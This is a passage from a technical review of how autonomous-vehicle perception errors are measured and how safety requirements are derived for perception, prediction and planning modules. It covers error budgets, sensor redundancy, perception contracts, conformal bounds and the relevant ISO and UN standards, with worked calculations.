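where the sum covers every report that would make the controller take the car from *s* to *s*′. This gives a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Standard software can then calculate the probability that the car meets the requirement.

A shorter version fits in one line. Suppose three frames remain, and the car must detect the pedestrian in at least two of them to stop in time. If the detection rate is *r*, the probability is

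3*r*²(1 − *r*) + *r*³

The probability is about 0.69 for *r* = 0.63 and 0.9997 for *r* = 0.99. The formula assumes that misses are independent. If a single lasting cause produces all of them, the probability for *r* = 0.99 is only 0.99.

Badithela and colleagues show that higher recall does not always help, because a detector tuned to miss fewer pedestrians also reports more who are not there, and the car then stops when it should not. Measured accuracy also depends on how engineers count detections. The planner only has to be told whether any pedestrians are on the crossing, not how many. But if any correct detection at the right distance counts, the detector gets credit for finding someone behind the car while missing the person in front. The team therefore divided the surroundings into patches about as wide as a car. Where only pedestrians were present within 10 m, the detector was right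 72% of the time when the researchers counted by distance alone and 65% when they counted by patch.

The calculated probabilities were far below the 0.999999 or more that such systems need. The researchers attribute this partly to using a single sensor and no tracker. The method also assumes that the pedestrian stands still and that perception gives her exact position, so it suits a waiting pedestrian better than one stepping out between parked cars.

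### Do ordinary scores predict good driving?

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether the detectors with the best ordinary scores also produce the best driving, which would make all this extra work unnecessary. They compared 16 lidar detectors in the simulator CARLA: eight designs, each saved halfway through training and at the end. Each detector drove the same 36 routes with the same tracker, planner and controller. The table shows how strongly each detection score correlated with the number of collisions and with the simulator's driving score, which combines progress with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The researchers give all values without a sign, and 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

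| Score on recorded data | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Change in end point of planned path | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The ordinary scores did well. The two that compare planned paths did worse than average precision, even though they used the same planner that drove the car. Like PKL, these two scores measure how much the plan changes, and Li and Yang's argument about harmless detours may explain the result. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score.

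These results support using ordinary scores to screen detectors, especially since scoring one takes about four minutes and driving the routes takes three days. They give weaker support for using the scores in a safety standard. Half of the detectors were only half trained, and a score that separates weak detectors from strong ones may not be able to rank two strong ones. Schreier and colleagues also caution that they used only one planner.

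Scores that measure distance from a recorded path are much worse at predicting driving performance. In earlier simulations, forecasting error on recordings was often a poor guide to driving performance, and the same is true of path error in complete driving systems. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares these systems' path errors with their driving scores in simulation. The rank correlation was −0.36, which has the expected sign but is too weak to distinguish from chance. One system, UniAD, had one of the smallest path errors but the second-worst driving score. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes a similar result from a study of 45 driving models, in which even the best open-loop measures only loosely predicted closed-loop driving.

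The 2026 comparison also covers the score from NAVSIM, a benchmark that grades planned paths on criteria such as collisions and progress. Across eight systems, the score's rank correlation with driving performance was 0.90, but the system with the third-best NAVSIM score came fifth in the driving test.

This difference is probably because a detected object has one correct position, while a planned path can be far from the recorded one and just as safe.

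### Adding errors on purpose

Hawasly and colleagues saved computation by replacing their detector with a perception error model. Such a model adds an error *ε* to the true scene *W* from the simulator:

perceived scene = *W* + *ε*

For each object, *ε* might shift the position by a random amount, change the speed or remove the object. Engineers estimate these errors beforehand by comparing the output of real perception software with the ground truth. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* sets these errors separately for different zones around the car, so the model can reproduce a blind spot by returning no objects from one zone.

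The model also has to reproduce how long errors last. Suppose the detector loses a visible pedestrian with a probability of 0.02 per frame and finds her again with a probability of 0.2 per frame. It then misses her in 9% of frames, and the probability that it misses her in any given five consecutive frames is 3.7%. If a model kept the same miss rate but treated frames as independent, that probability would be about six in a million, and a planner tested with it would almost never face a long run of misses.

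*A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* reports that several simplified models of a detector fitted the training data about equally well, but the planner behaved differently with each. Engineers should therefore compare the driving that such a model produces with the driving that the real detector produces, as well as comparing their errors.

An error model can also support a mathematical proof. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents missed detections as random switches between modes, adds random noise to the measurements, and derives a condition under which the average squared control error stays below a fixed limit.

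A version with one variable shows how the condition works. A car follows another, and control is trying to correct an error in the gap between them. While perception detects the car in front, the error shrinks at rate *k*. While perception misses it, the error grows at rate *g*. Perception loses the car in front at rate *p* and finds it again at rate *r*. The condition then becomes

*r* > 2*g* + *gp*/*k*

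With *k* = 0.5, *g* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.2 per second, *r* must exceed 0.48 per second, so detection gaps must average less than 2.1 s. If perception loses the car in front twice as often, the limit only drops to 1.8 s. The length of the gaps matters more than their frequency, as in the earlier car-following simulations.

A limit on the average squared error does not rule out a collision, because the error can occasionally be much larger than average. The proof also assumes that the chance of finding a lost object is the same at every moment, however long perception has missed it. This assumption is wrong for a pedestrian whom the detector keeps missing because of her posture.

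### Finding rare failures

Ordinary simulation finds rare failures slowly. If a planner fails only after five misses in a row, and each miss independently has a 10% chance of happening, the failure occurs in one run in 100,000.

Engineers can use importance sampling to speed this up. They raise the probability of a miss from 0.1 to 0.5, so that one run in 32 fails, and then weight each failure by (0.1/0.5)⁵, or 0.00032, to correct for the change. Multiplying 1/32 by 0.00032 gives the correct rate of one in 100,000. A thousand runs produce about 31 failures and estimate the rate to within roughly 18%. Ordinary simulation would need about 3.2 million runs for the same precision.

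The result depends on the accuracy of the error model. If the model assumes that misses are independent and they are not, importance sampling will quickly produce a wrong estimate. Yan and colleagues cite researchers who used error models to estimate how often an emergency braking system fails, and who argue that photorealistic images may be unnecessary if the model captures the distribution of errors. That condition is hard to meet for rare failures, because developers have the least data on the most important errors.

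Another method uses the results so far to choose the next test. A statistical model estimates how badly the car will drive at each size of error and how uncertain that estimate is. A search rule then picks the next error to test near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable driving. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used this method to study whether a planner drives better when the predictor outputs its uncertainty.

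### When an uncertainty estimate helps

Their test system combined a neural predictor, a planner and a controller, and ran on scenes from nuScenes. They added errors to the recent acceleration and steering of the nearest road user, then measured the share of these errors for which the average driving cost stayed below a chosen limit.

They measured uncertainty either by the spread of the most likely forecast or by how evenly the predictor divided its probability among forecasts. When uncertainty was high, the planner could either keep further away from the other road user or favour staying in its lane and give less weight to the forecast. They also used two cost functions. One covered collision risk, progress, lane keeping and control effort, and the other depended only on how close the car came to others.

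| Uncertainty measure and response | Errors tolerated, overall cost | Errors tolerated, distance cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 3.6% |
| Spread of likeliest forecast, keep away | 0% | 3.6% |
| Spread of likeliest forecast, keep lane | 100% | 0% |
| Division among forecasts, keep away | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| Division among forecasts, keep lane | 100% | 0% |

Both designs that favoured lane keeping tolerated every error when judged by the overall cost and none when judged by the distance cost. Two of the five terms in the overall cost reward good lane keeping, which helps explain the difference. The design that did best on distance kept further away when forecasts disagreed, and it tolerated about twice as many errors as the design without an uncertainty estimate.

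The same uncertainty estimate therefore helped or harmed depending on how the planner used it. A standard could require a predictor's probabilities to be well calibrated, but that alone would not show that they make the car drive more safely. Deglurkar and colleagues also describe how to derive a limit on calibration error from a limit on the whole system's failures.

### Probing the planner with hypothetical objects

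Engineers can also use the planner to find where an undetected object would matter. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, do this while the car is driving, to save computation. A detector first processes a small, low-resolution version of the camera image. The software then inserts a hypothetical object at many positions in turn and checks whether the planner's action would change. If *S* is the set of detected objects and π(*S*) the action that the planner chooses, the sensitive positions are

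*Z* = {*x* : π(*S* + an object at *x*) ≠ π(*S*)}

The detector re-examines only those parts of the image at higher resolution, along with the detected objects that led to the current action. If the action changes, the software repeats the process.

The main test uses a simple planner with three actions. The planner keeps going, slows down if stopping short of an object requires braking at 1 m/s² or more, or brakes hard if it requires 3.5 m/s² or more. At 50 km/h with no delay, the car must brake at 3.5 m/s² to stop for a stationary object about 28 m ahead in its path. If the car is already slowing down, another stationary object changes the action only if it is within that distance. If the car is already braking hard, no other object can change the action, and the software checks only whether the object it is braking for is real.

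On three sets of recorded drives, the method used about a quarter as many pixels as a detector that processed the whole image at higher resolution, and it chose the same action in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames. Depending on the dataset, it found 41% to 75% of the objects that required braking but were missing from the low-resolution results, but only 24% to 45% of the pedestrians and cyclists among them. The full higher-resolution detector also missed most of the objects that the method failed to find.

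Pham Cong and colleagues prove that the action always matches the one produced with the full detector if two conditions hold. The detector must give the same results on part of an image as on the whole, and the re-examined parts must cover every sensitive position. Real images meet these conditions only approximately. The proof also covers only certain types of planner, and a matching action may still be wrong because the full detector can be wrong.

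### Can a score that depends on one planner be a common standard?

Li and Yang warn engineers to compare scores from their method only if the same planner produced them. Ivanovic and Pavone make a stronger objection to PKL, arguing that a worse score may not show whether the detector has got worse or the planner handles its errors badly. They add that a fixed planner may give better scores to detectors whose output happens to suit it.

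*Check Your Blind Spots* gives a rough estimate of how much the choice of planner matters. The researchers took the image regions that were sensitive for a planner driving straight ahead and applied them to a planner following a curved path. The second planner chose the same action as with the full detector in 94.6% to 97.1% of frames, compared with 97.1% to 98.5% when it used its own regions. The gap was small in ordinary driving but much larger in the braking frames, which matter most. F1 for braking, a score that combines precision and recall, was 4 to 12 points lower with the other planner's regions.

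A planner's weaknesses also carry over into the score. The braking planner in that study considers only objects within 1.2 m of the centre of the car's path. A pedestrian 2 m to the side and walking towards the road would not change its action, so failing to detect her would count as harmless in any score based on this planner.

A regulator could publish a reference planner and use it to score every detector. The scores would be comparable, but they would be based on a planner that no car on sale uses, and developers would have an incentive to tune their detectors to it. Ivanovic and Pavone's cost function, which they fitted to human driving, does not depend on any company's planner, but it still contains judgements. In their current version for nuScenes, the penalty for being close to other road users has about 50 times the weight of the penalty for being close to their forecast positions.

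The best reply to the objection is to use safety zones, which depend on speed, delay, braking and assumptions about how other road users may move, but not on how a particular planner weighs its options. Two companies whose cars have the same delay and brakes could therefore face the same test. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) is another attempt at a cautious estimate of which moving objects perception needs to detect.

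Because the zones are drawn so cautiously, they include many objects that pose no danger. On an ordinary two-way street, every oncoming car within 62 m would count, although nearly all will stay in their lane. Suppose a zone-based test contains 1,000 objects, of which only 20 would have affected the driving. A detector that misses ten objects has a recall of 99%, whether those ten are among the 20 or the other 980. Large zones therefore bring back part of the problem they were meant to solve, unless the standard allows almost no misses.

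Topan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition*, acknowledge that the original zones are usually larger than necessary and make them smaller by calculating them for particular manoeuvres. A car driving straight on, for example, does not need the zone for a left turn. This brings back some dependence on the planner, which chooses the manoeuvre, but the dependence is much weaker because an assessor could calculate the zone for a left turn in advance and use it for every car with the same speed, delay and brakes.

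Zones are less useful for assessing false detections than missed objects. Missing a pedestrian in the zone is dangerous with any planner, because no planner can brake for someone it has no data on. A false detection in the same place is dangerous only if the planner brakes for it, and how hard it brakes determines whether a motorcyclist behind can stop.

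## Deriving module requirements from a safety target for the whole vehicle

Safety zones and planner-based scores show which errors matter most, but not how many are acceptable. To determine that, engineers start with a limit on how often the whole vehicle may cause harm and work out what each module must achieve for the vehicle to stay within it.

### The error budget

An error budget is the share of the vehicle's permitted failure rate that developers give to one module. For example, if the vehicle may have one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, developers would divide that rate, equal to 100 failures per billion hours, among the modules.

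| Module | Permitted dangerous failures per billion hours |
|---|---|
| Perception | 40 |
| Prediction | 20 |
| Planning | 20 |
| Localisation | 10 |
| Control | 10 |
| Whole vehicle | 100 |

If any module's failure can cause harm, the vehicle's failure probability obeys

*P*(vehicle fails) ≤ *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ

This holds whether or not the failures are independent, so the sum is a safe basis for a budget, but it is often pessimistic. If one cause makes two modules fail together, the sum counts the event twice. Also, most failures are harmless. If only one missed pedestrian in 100 is in the car's path, treating every miss as dangerous makes the budget 100 times too strict. *MTBF Model for AVs* therefore combines perception errors with the vehicle's expected use and the traffic it meets before calculating a failure rate for the vehicle.

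The sum counts only cases in which a module breaks its requirement. It omits cases in which the car does something dangerous even though perception and planning both meet their requirements, as in the closed-lane example. The budget therefore works only if the vehicle is safe whenever every module meets its requirement.

How to split the total risk among modules is partly a matter of judgement. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated …*, suggest giving perception between a tenth and a half of it, and call for more research and public debate on the figure.

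### From injury statistics to a braking decision

BMW divided its safety target for the whole vehicle first among dangerous situations and then among components. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which BMW used for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. The system works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper's examples use numbers chosen for clarity rather than realism.

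The target is that the system should injure fewer people than human drivers do. In the example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours. Each dangerous situation gets part of the permitted total, and its risk is

*R* = *λ* × *b* × *c* × *i*

Here *λ* is how often the situation occurs, *b* the probability that the system responds dangerously, *c* the probability that a collision follows, and *i* the probability that the collision causes the injury in question.

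Suppose the car in front steers around a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes. The system encounters this situation once every 50 hours. If it fails to respond, it always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal. With a limit of one death in a billion hours, the probability of failing to respond, *b*, can be at most 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one failure in 2 million encounters.

The same formula can show that a hazard needs no requirement. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree would fall into the gap between the car and the one ahead about six times in a billion hours. Even if the system never reacted, the risk would be small enough to accept. If the calculated failure rate required for automatic lane changes were lower than the planned sensors could achieve, Werling and colleagues would leave the function out.

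Perception has to detect the stopped vehicle before anything else can respond, so it can fail at most once in 2 million encounters too. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 6 million encounters without a failure. At one encounter every 50 hours, that means about 300 million hours of driving.

### Two channels and a shared cause

Redundancy offers a way to reduce that number. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss a hazard once in 1,000 encounters. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard once in a million encounters. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses come from a cause that defeats both. With *p* for the miss rate of one channel and *β* for the shared part, the probability that both miss is

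*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

This comes to 51 in a million, about 50 times higher. The shared cause accounts for almost all of it. If developers cut each channel's rate tenfold but the shared part stayed at 5%, the combined rate would fall about tenfold, rather than the hundredfold possible with independent channels.

In the BMW example, camera, lidar and radar channels each track objects and check the distance to them, and the car brakes hard if at least two channels request it. A single channel therefore cannot prevent braking by missing an object or cause it by detecting one that isn't there. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, one channel misses none, another misses one and the third misses two. Werling and colleagues calculate from this that two or more channels will fail together in about 11 of a million encounters. Testing the car as a single unit would take about 100,000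 encounters to reach the same estimate, 100 times as many.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which those 1,000 encounters can hardly test. If spray from a lorry blinded all three sensors in one encounter in 10,000, the true failure rate would be ten times the estimate. A sample of 1,000 encounters would contain no such case nine times out of ten.

Shared causes of sensor failure are easy to find. Radar and lidar can both confuse a stationary object with its background, as Werling and colleagues note. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds faults that arise before fusion, such as delayed data or a calibration error that shifts every position while each sensor still appears healthy. Each type of sensor also preserves only part of the information the car needs, as *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out.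 A radar that works in fog, for example, cannot replace a camera for reading traffic lights.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues for two independent sensing channels instead of one that fuses everything. But neural networks tend to make errors on the same inputs, even when they are trained separately. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks with different data and designs to classify small images such as handwritten characters. Even for the most diverse networks, the correlation between errors was close to 0.60. If two channels each miss once in 1,000, a correlation of 0.60 would make double misses 600 times as frequent as independence predicts. Special training removed the correlation but made the individual networks worse. Cameras and lidar on a road differ far more than these networks did, so the correlation in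 a car may well be lower. But even a correlation of 0.05 would make double misses about 50 times as frequent as independence predicts.

Werling and colleagues model known shared causes explicitly. Suppose 2% of encounters happen in heavy spray, and each channel misses 4% of hazards in spray and 0.02% elsewhere. Each channel's overall miss rate is still about one in 1,000, but both miss the same hazard 32 times in a million, even if nothing other than spray links their errors. Engineers can estimate the separate rates with much less data than they would need to count double misses directly, but only for causes they have thought of.

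### Proving a braking system safe, or unsafe

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, derive a perception requirement without assuming independence. In their example, a car drives at constant speed along a straight single-lane road on which stationary objects occasionally appear. Perception estimates the distance to the nearest object several times a second, using each frame separately. When an estimate falls below a threshold, the car brakes fully until it stops. The threshold is longer than the braking distance, so perception gets several chances, and the car hits the object only if every estimate made in the spare distance is too long. Therefore

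collisions per km = objects per km × *P*(every estimate is too long)

The probability that every distance estimate is too long cannot exceed the probability that any particular one is. To meet the target, it is therefore sufficient to limit how often perception overestimates the distance at one chosen point. Suppose the target is one collision in 100,000 km, and there is less than one object per 100 km. The car meets the target if perception overestimates the distance at that point in less than 0.1% of approaches, even if an overestimate there always means that all the other estimates are too long.

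A necessary condition, by contrast, is one that perception must meet for the car to meet its target. Here Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume that errors in different frames are independent. This is roughly the best case, since an overestimate in one frame usually makes another more likely in the next. Suppose there are exactly 0.01 objects per km and perception makes three estimates for each object, each with the same probability *p* of being bad. The car then fails its target if *p*³, the probability that all three are bad, is above 0.001, so *p* must not exceed 10%.

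An error rate below 0.1% therefore proves this car safe, and one above 10% proves it unsafe. Between those limits, the car's safety depends on how errors in successive frames are related, so an assessor also has to test sequences of frames. With ten chances, the upper limit rises to 50% and the lower limit stays at 0.1%.

The approach requires much less driving than a direct road test. For a stricter target of one collision in a million km, the researchers calculate that 15,922 perception samples and 26,498 km of road with counted objects would usually be enough for 90% confidence, if the true rates were half the permitted ones. A direct road test would need at least 2.3 million km without a collision. Developers can also keep the object count if they replace the detector, and the perception results if they move to another region.

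That last step needs care because objects in the new region may be harder to detect. A detector tested on cardboard boxes could have a very low error rate and still miss fallen branches. Vaicenavicius and colleagues call their example greatly simplified. It has no moving objects and no tracker, and needless braking does no harm because no vehicle is following.

### Searching for the errors a car can tolerate

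Engineers usually cannot write down such a formula when traffic is moving and the planner is complicated. In *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Singh, Hari and colleagues propose finding the limits by simulation. They start with a scenario that the car handles safely when it has perfect information. At each time step, they add errors to the positions, speeds and other values that the planner receives, and record whether the car comes too close to anything. They call the boundary around all the harmless sequences of errors the "safe contour".

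They then convert the contour into requirements. For localisation, these are limits on the error along and across the road. For perception, they are the distances ahead of, behind and to the sides of the car within which the system must detect objects correctly. Each requirement traces back to a simulated scenario that goes wrong without it. The limits can also vary by place, requiring more accurate localisation at a busy junction than on an empty rural road.

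If one value can have ten different errors at each of 100 time steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences to search. Singh and colleagues at NVIDIA suggest ignoring impossible errors, such as a car in the sky, and objects that could not collide with the vehicle. They also suggest using a simple simulator that skips the sensor images and runs 100 to 1,000 times faster. They report no results, so it is hard to tell how well these shortcuts work. A search that samples the contour could also miss a small unsafe region inside it.

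Separate limits also exclude some combinations of errors that were safe in simulation. Suppose a car stays safe as long as its localisation error and its perception error, both measured across the road, add up to no more than 0.5 m. An equal split would limit each error to 0.25 m. A car with a localisation error of 0.1 m and a perception error of 0.35 m would then fail the perception requirement although it is safe. These two limits exclude half of the safe combinations. A manufacturer can choose a different split to suit its modules, but a regulator who fixed one split for everybody would reject some safe cars.

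### Working back from the collision

Engineers can also start with a dangerous behaviour and work out, module by module, which inputs would produce it. Computer scientists use a similar method, called weakest-precondition reasoning, to prove that programs are correct.

Take a car that approaches a stationary vehicle, braking gently at 2 m/s² so as to stop 5 m behind it. The dangerous behaviour is a pause in braking. Suppose the planner holds its speed whenever the vehicle disappears from the object list. When the vehicle reappears, the car needs 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At speed *v*, the longest gap that still avoids contact is

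*T* = *v*/6 + 5/*v* − 0.5

At 50 km/h, this limit is 2.2 s. It is shortest, at 1.3 s, when the car has slowed to about 20 km/h and is much closer. At ten frames a second, that is 13 frames, so the tracker must never lose the vehicle for more than 13 frames in a row.

If the tracker keeps a lost object in its list for nine frames, the detector may miss the vehicle for 22 frames in a row, provided the tracker had already picked it up. Engineers who do not want to rely on this can limit the detector to 13 missed frames in a row. That is stricter than necessary for a vehicle already being tracked, but it also covers one that the tracker has not yet picked up.

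This derivation sets a limit on unbroken gaps in detection, which an average miss rate cannot do. Engineers can work backward only through modules whose behavior they can write down, such as a simple planner or tracker. They cannot do this for a neural network, so for the detector they have to measure how often such gaps occur in recorded approaches and compare the result with the error budget.

### Contracts between modules

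An assume-guarantee contract specifies what a module's output must satisfy when its inputs meet stated conditions. The detector's contract might guarantee detection gaps of no more than 13 frames for vehicles within 60 m, assuming daylight, clean lenses and no heavy rain. The planner's contract might guarantee that the car stops in time, assuming detection gaps of no more than 13 frames. If each module's guarantee satisfies the next module's assumption, engineers can combine the guarantees into a claim about the whole car.

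*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a formal version called a perception contract. Let *x* be the true state of the car and its surroundings, *e* the weather and other conditions, and *h*(*x*, *e*) the output of perception. The contract *M*(*x*) is the set of outputs permitted in state *x*. It must meet two conditions.

Conformance: *h*(*x*, *e*) is always in *M*(*x*)

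Correctness: if the controller acts on any output in *M*(*x*), the car stays safe

Suppose the contract lets perception misjudge the distance to a stationary object by up to 10%. The car needs 23 m to stop from 50 km/h, and the planner brakes when the estimated distance falls to 26 m. The true distance is then at least 26/1.1 = 23.6 m, which is more than 23 m, so the contract is correct. Engineers can check this with arithmetic, but they have to test a neural network to find out whether it conforms to the contract by staying within 10% in every kind of weather.

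A guarantee without exceptions is rarely realistic for perception. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, therefore describe perception by ranges of probability. If tests suggest a miss rate between 3% and 6%, their kind of model allows any rate in that range, and software calculates the worst result for the whole system. This result is conservative as long as the true rate lies within the range. They tried the method on automatic braking in the CARLA simulator with the detector YOLO11.

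### Guarantees from past errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a record of past errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose engineers measure the error in a pedestrian's estimated position in 999 separate cases and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 990th error is 1.8 m, the next error has a probability of at least 99% of being no larger than 1.8 m. In general, for *n* cases and a permitted failure probability *α*, the bound is the error at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, in the sorted list.

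The method is attractive for perception because it requires neither a model of the neural network nor a particular distribution of errors. It assumes only that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. A hundred successive frames of one pedestrian do not count as a hundred separate cases.

The result is an average over all conditions. If 9% of the cases are at night, the bound could hold 99.9% of the time by day and only 90% of the time at night, and still reach 99% overall. It also applies to one prediction, so over 100 predictions the guarantee allows for an average of one failure. For a failure probability of one in a million, engineers need at least 999,999 cases to get a finite bound. As with protection levels in localisation, a pedestrian whom the detector misses has no estimated position to bound.

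*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines such bounds with equations for the vehicle's movement to calculate everywhere the vehicle could end up. If the bounds are loose, the overestimate grows with each time step until the result is useless. The method therefore uses different bounds for different states. If distance errors are 0.3 m at 10 m and 3 m at 60 m, for instance, a single bound would have to allow for 3 m even at 10 m.

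A car can also use the bounds to choose what to do. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) enlarges detected obstacles to allow for perception errors before a controller steers around them. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), perception outputs a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and a "shield" allows only actions that are safe in all of them. If the set contains both an empty road and a pedestrian at the kerb, the car may not drive as if the road were empty. The researchers tested the shield on software that guides aircraft along taxiways.

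### Checking the contract while driving

A car on the road cannot check a perception contract directly, because it has no access to the true state. For each output of perception, Miao and colleagues instead estimate the set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. With a 10% error in distance, an estimate of 26 m means that the true distance could be anywhere from 23.6 m to 28.9 m, so the controller would act as if the object were 23.6 m away. They prove that this keeps the car safe as long as perception conforms to the contract.

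They trained a neural network to produce these sets from about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs, and tested it in CARLA on a car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. All 54 ended safely with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather did with real perception. With the correction, 33 of the other 45 (73%) also ended safely, and those drives took on average only 2.8% longer.

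In the 12 remaining failures, the true state had fallen outside the estimated set. The proof requires the set to contain the true state, which it did only 91.2% of the time on separate test data. With the same perception software, the correction prevented failure in all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and only six with the third. A certificate for the corrected perception module would therefore have meant little unless it specified the controller.

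Other checks look for broken assumptions. In *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), each module has its own monitors, and a graph records which modules depend on which. When the researchers caused a localisation fault, the software immediately marked the perception checks that depended on localisation to be ignored. This helps engineers find the original fault among many alarms. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes methods for deriving monitors from the safety case, so that a claim such as "the lenses are clean" has its own monitor. It also mentions Zoox's "robot monitor", which maintains an overall assessment of the vehicle's health.

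BMW's system checks whether the car itself is in a safe state. A main channel fuses data from all the sensors and plans a comfortable path. There are also three sets of safety limits, each based on a single sensor channel. According to Werling and colleagues, the car switches to a safe fallback path if its current state violates two or more of these sets. The check works without identifying which module caused the error, but a single cause that affects two of the sensors can make the check fail.

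### Rare events, new conditions and updates

Setting a safety budget for each module may only move the problem of rare events from the vehicle to its modules. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that directly proving perception safe would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images, which would cost about €1.2 trillion to label, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Using two independent channels reduces the testing to a manageable amount. If perception is allowed one fatal accident per 5 billion km, a direct test would need 15 billion km without one, while their formula requires only about 260,000 km for each channel.

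But someone has to show that the channels are independent. Testers would need the same 15 billion km to prove by counting alone that the channels fail together no more than once in 5 billion km. The best alternative is to test where misses are common. If each channel misses 10% of pedestrians in dense fog, independent channels would both miss the same pedestrian in about ten of 1,000 encounters. Sixty double misses would refute independence, while ten would be good evidence that the channels are independent in fog, though not that they are free of other shared causes of failure. The rest of the argument has to come from knowledge of how the sensors work, which is weaker evidence than a count but much better than none.

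Guarantees also weaken when conditions change. A conformal bound calculated from summer recordings is not guaranteed to hold in snow, and a count of road debris may be wrong after a storm. Developers can restrict the ODD, collect new data and recalculate. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) makes checking against new data a formal step. It verifies the system using a model with ranges of perception error, then validates that model in the environment where the system will operate. This validation detects changes already present when engineers collect their data, but detecting later changes requires a monitor in the car.

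Finally, a change in one module can invalidate another module's budget. If the developers of the car approaching the stationary vehicle decide to brake later, at 3 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², the longest safe gap in detection falls from 13 frames to seven, and an unchanged detector may no longer be good enough. Waymo's trouble with school buses similarly began when new forecasts triggered an existing rule in the planner.

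Contracts make such a problem easier to find. The planner's developers have to declare that they now assume gaps of no more than seven frames, which visibly conflicts with the maximum of 13 in the detector's contract. If the company has kept its recordings, it can check the detector against the new limit in an afternoon. However, a car that brakes later also records different images, so the company would still have to repeat some of the driving.

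## What standards and regulators require of each module

A company that writes contracts between its modules usually sets the limits in those contracts itself. Standards and regulations restrict that choice mostly by controlling how the company justifies the limits. The table covers six engineering standards and the United Nations rules of June 2026. It omits IEEE 2846, which covers only assumptions about how other road users may move.

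| Document | What it requires of a module | Does it set a number? | Errors passed between modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Design and test methods that depend on how dangerous a fault would be | Only for hardware failures | Lost, late or corrupted messages |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Separate verification of sensing, planning and actuation | No | Yes, including several weak outputs that cause harm together |
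| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety requirements, suitable data and tests for each machine-learned part | No | Through requirements derived from the surrounding system |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Evidence that supports a safety case for the whole system | No | Through a layered safety case |
| UL 4600 (2020, later revised) | Separate arguments for perception, prediction, planning and control | No | As part of the safety case |
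| ISO 34502 (2022) | Tests of the vehicle that put stress on perception, traffic judgement or vehicle control | No | By combining kinds of stress |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (2026) | Evidence about the whole system, which may include modules | Not for a module | Only as part of the safety case |

### A failure rate for computers, but not for detectors

Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults, engineers first list hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, such as a failure to brake. They rate each one by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still control the car. Each hazard then receives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, or QM ("quality management"), which means that ordinary quality control is enough. Every part that could cause the hazard inherits its rating.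 The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International describes how engineers work from vehicle-level goals towards requirements for sensors, object tracking, prediction and planning.

For hardware at ASIL D, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random failure per 100 million hours. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard specifies methods for designing, reviewing and testing it instead of a failure rate. A computer can therefore meet the ASIL D target while running a detector that misses one pedestrian in ten.

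Engineers must also guard the interfaces between modules against messages that arrive late, damaged, twice, out of order or not at all. These checks will not detect that a pedestrian is missing from an object list that arrives on time and undamaged.

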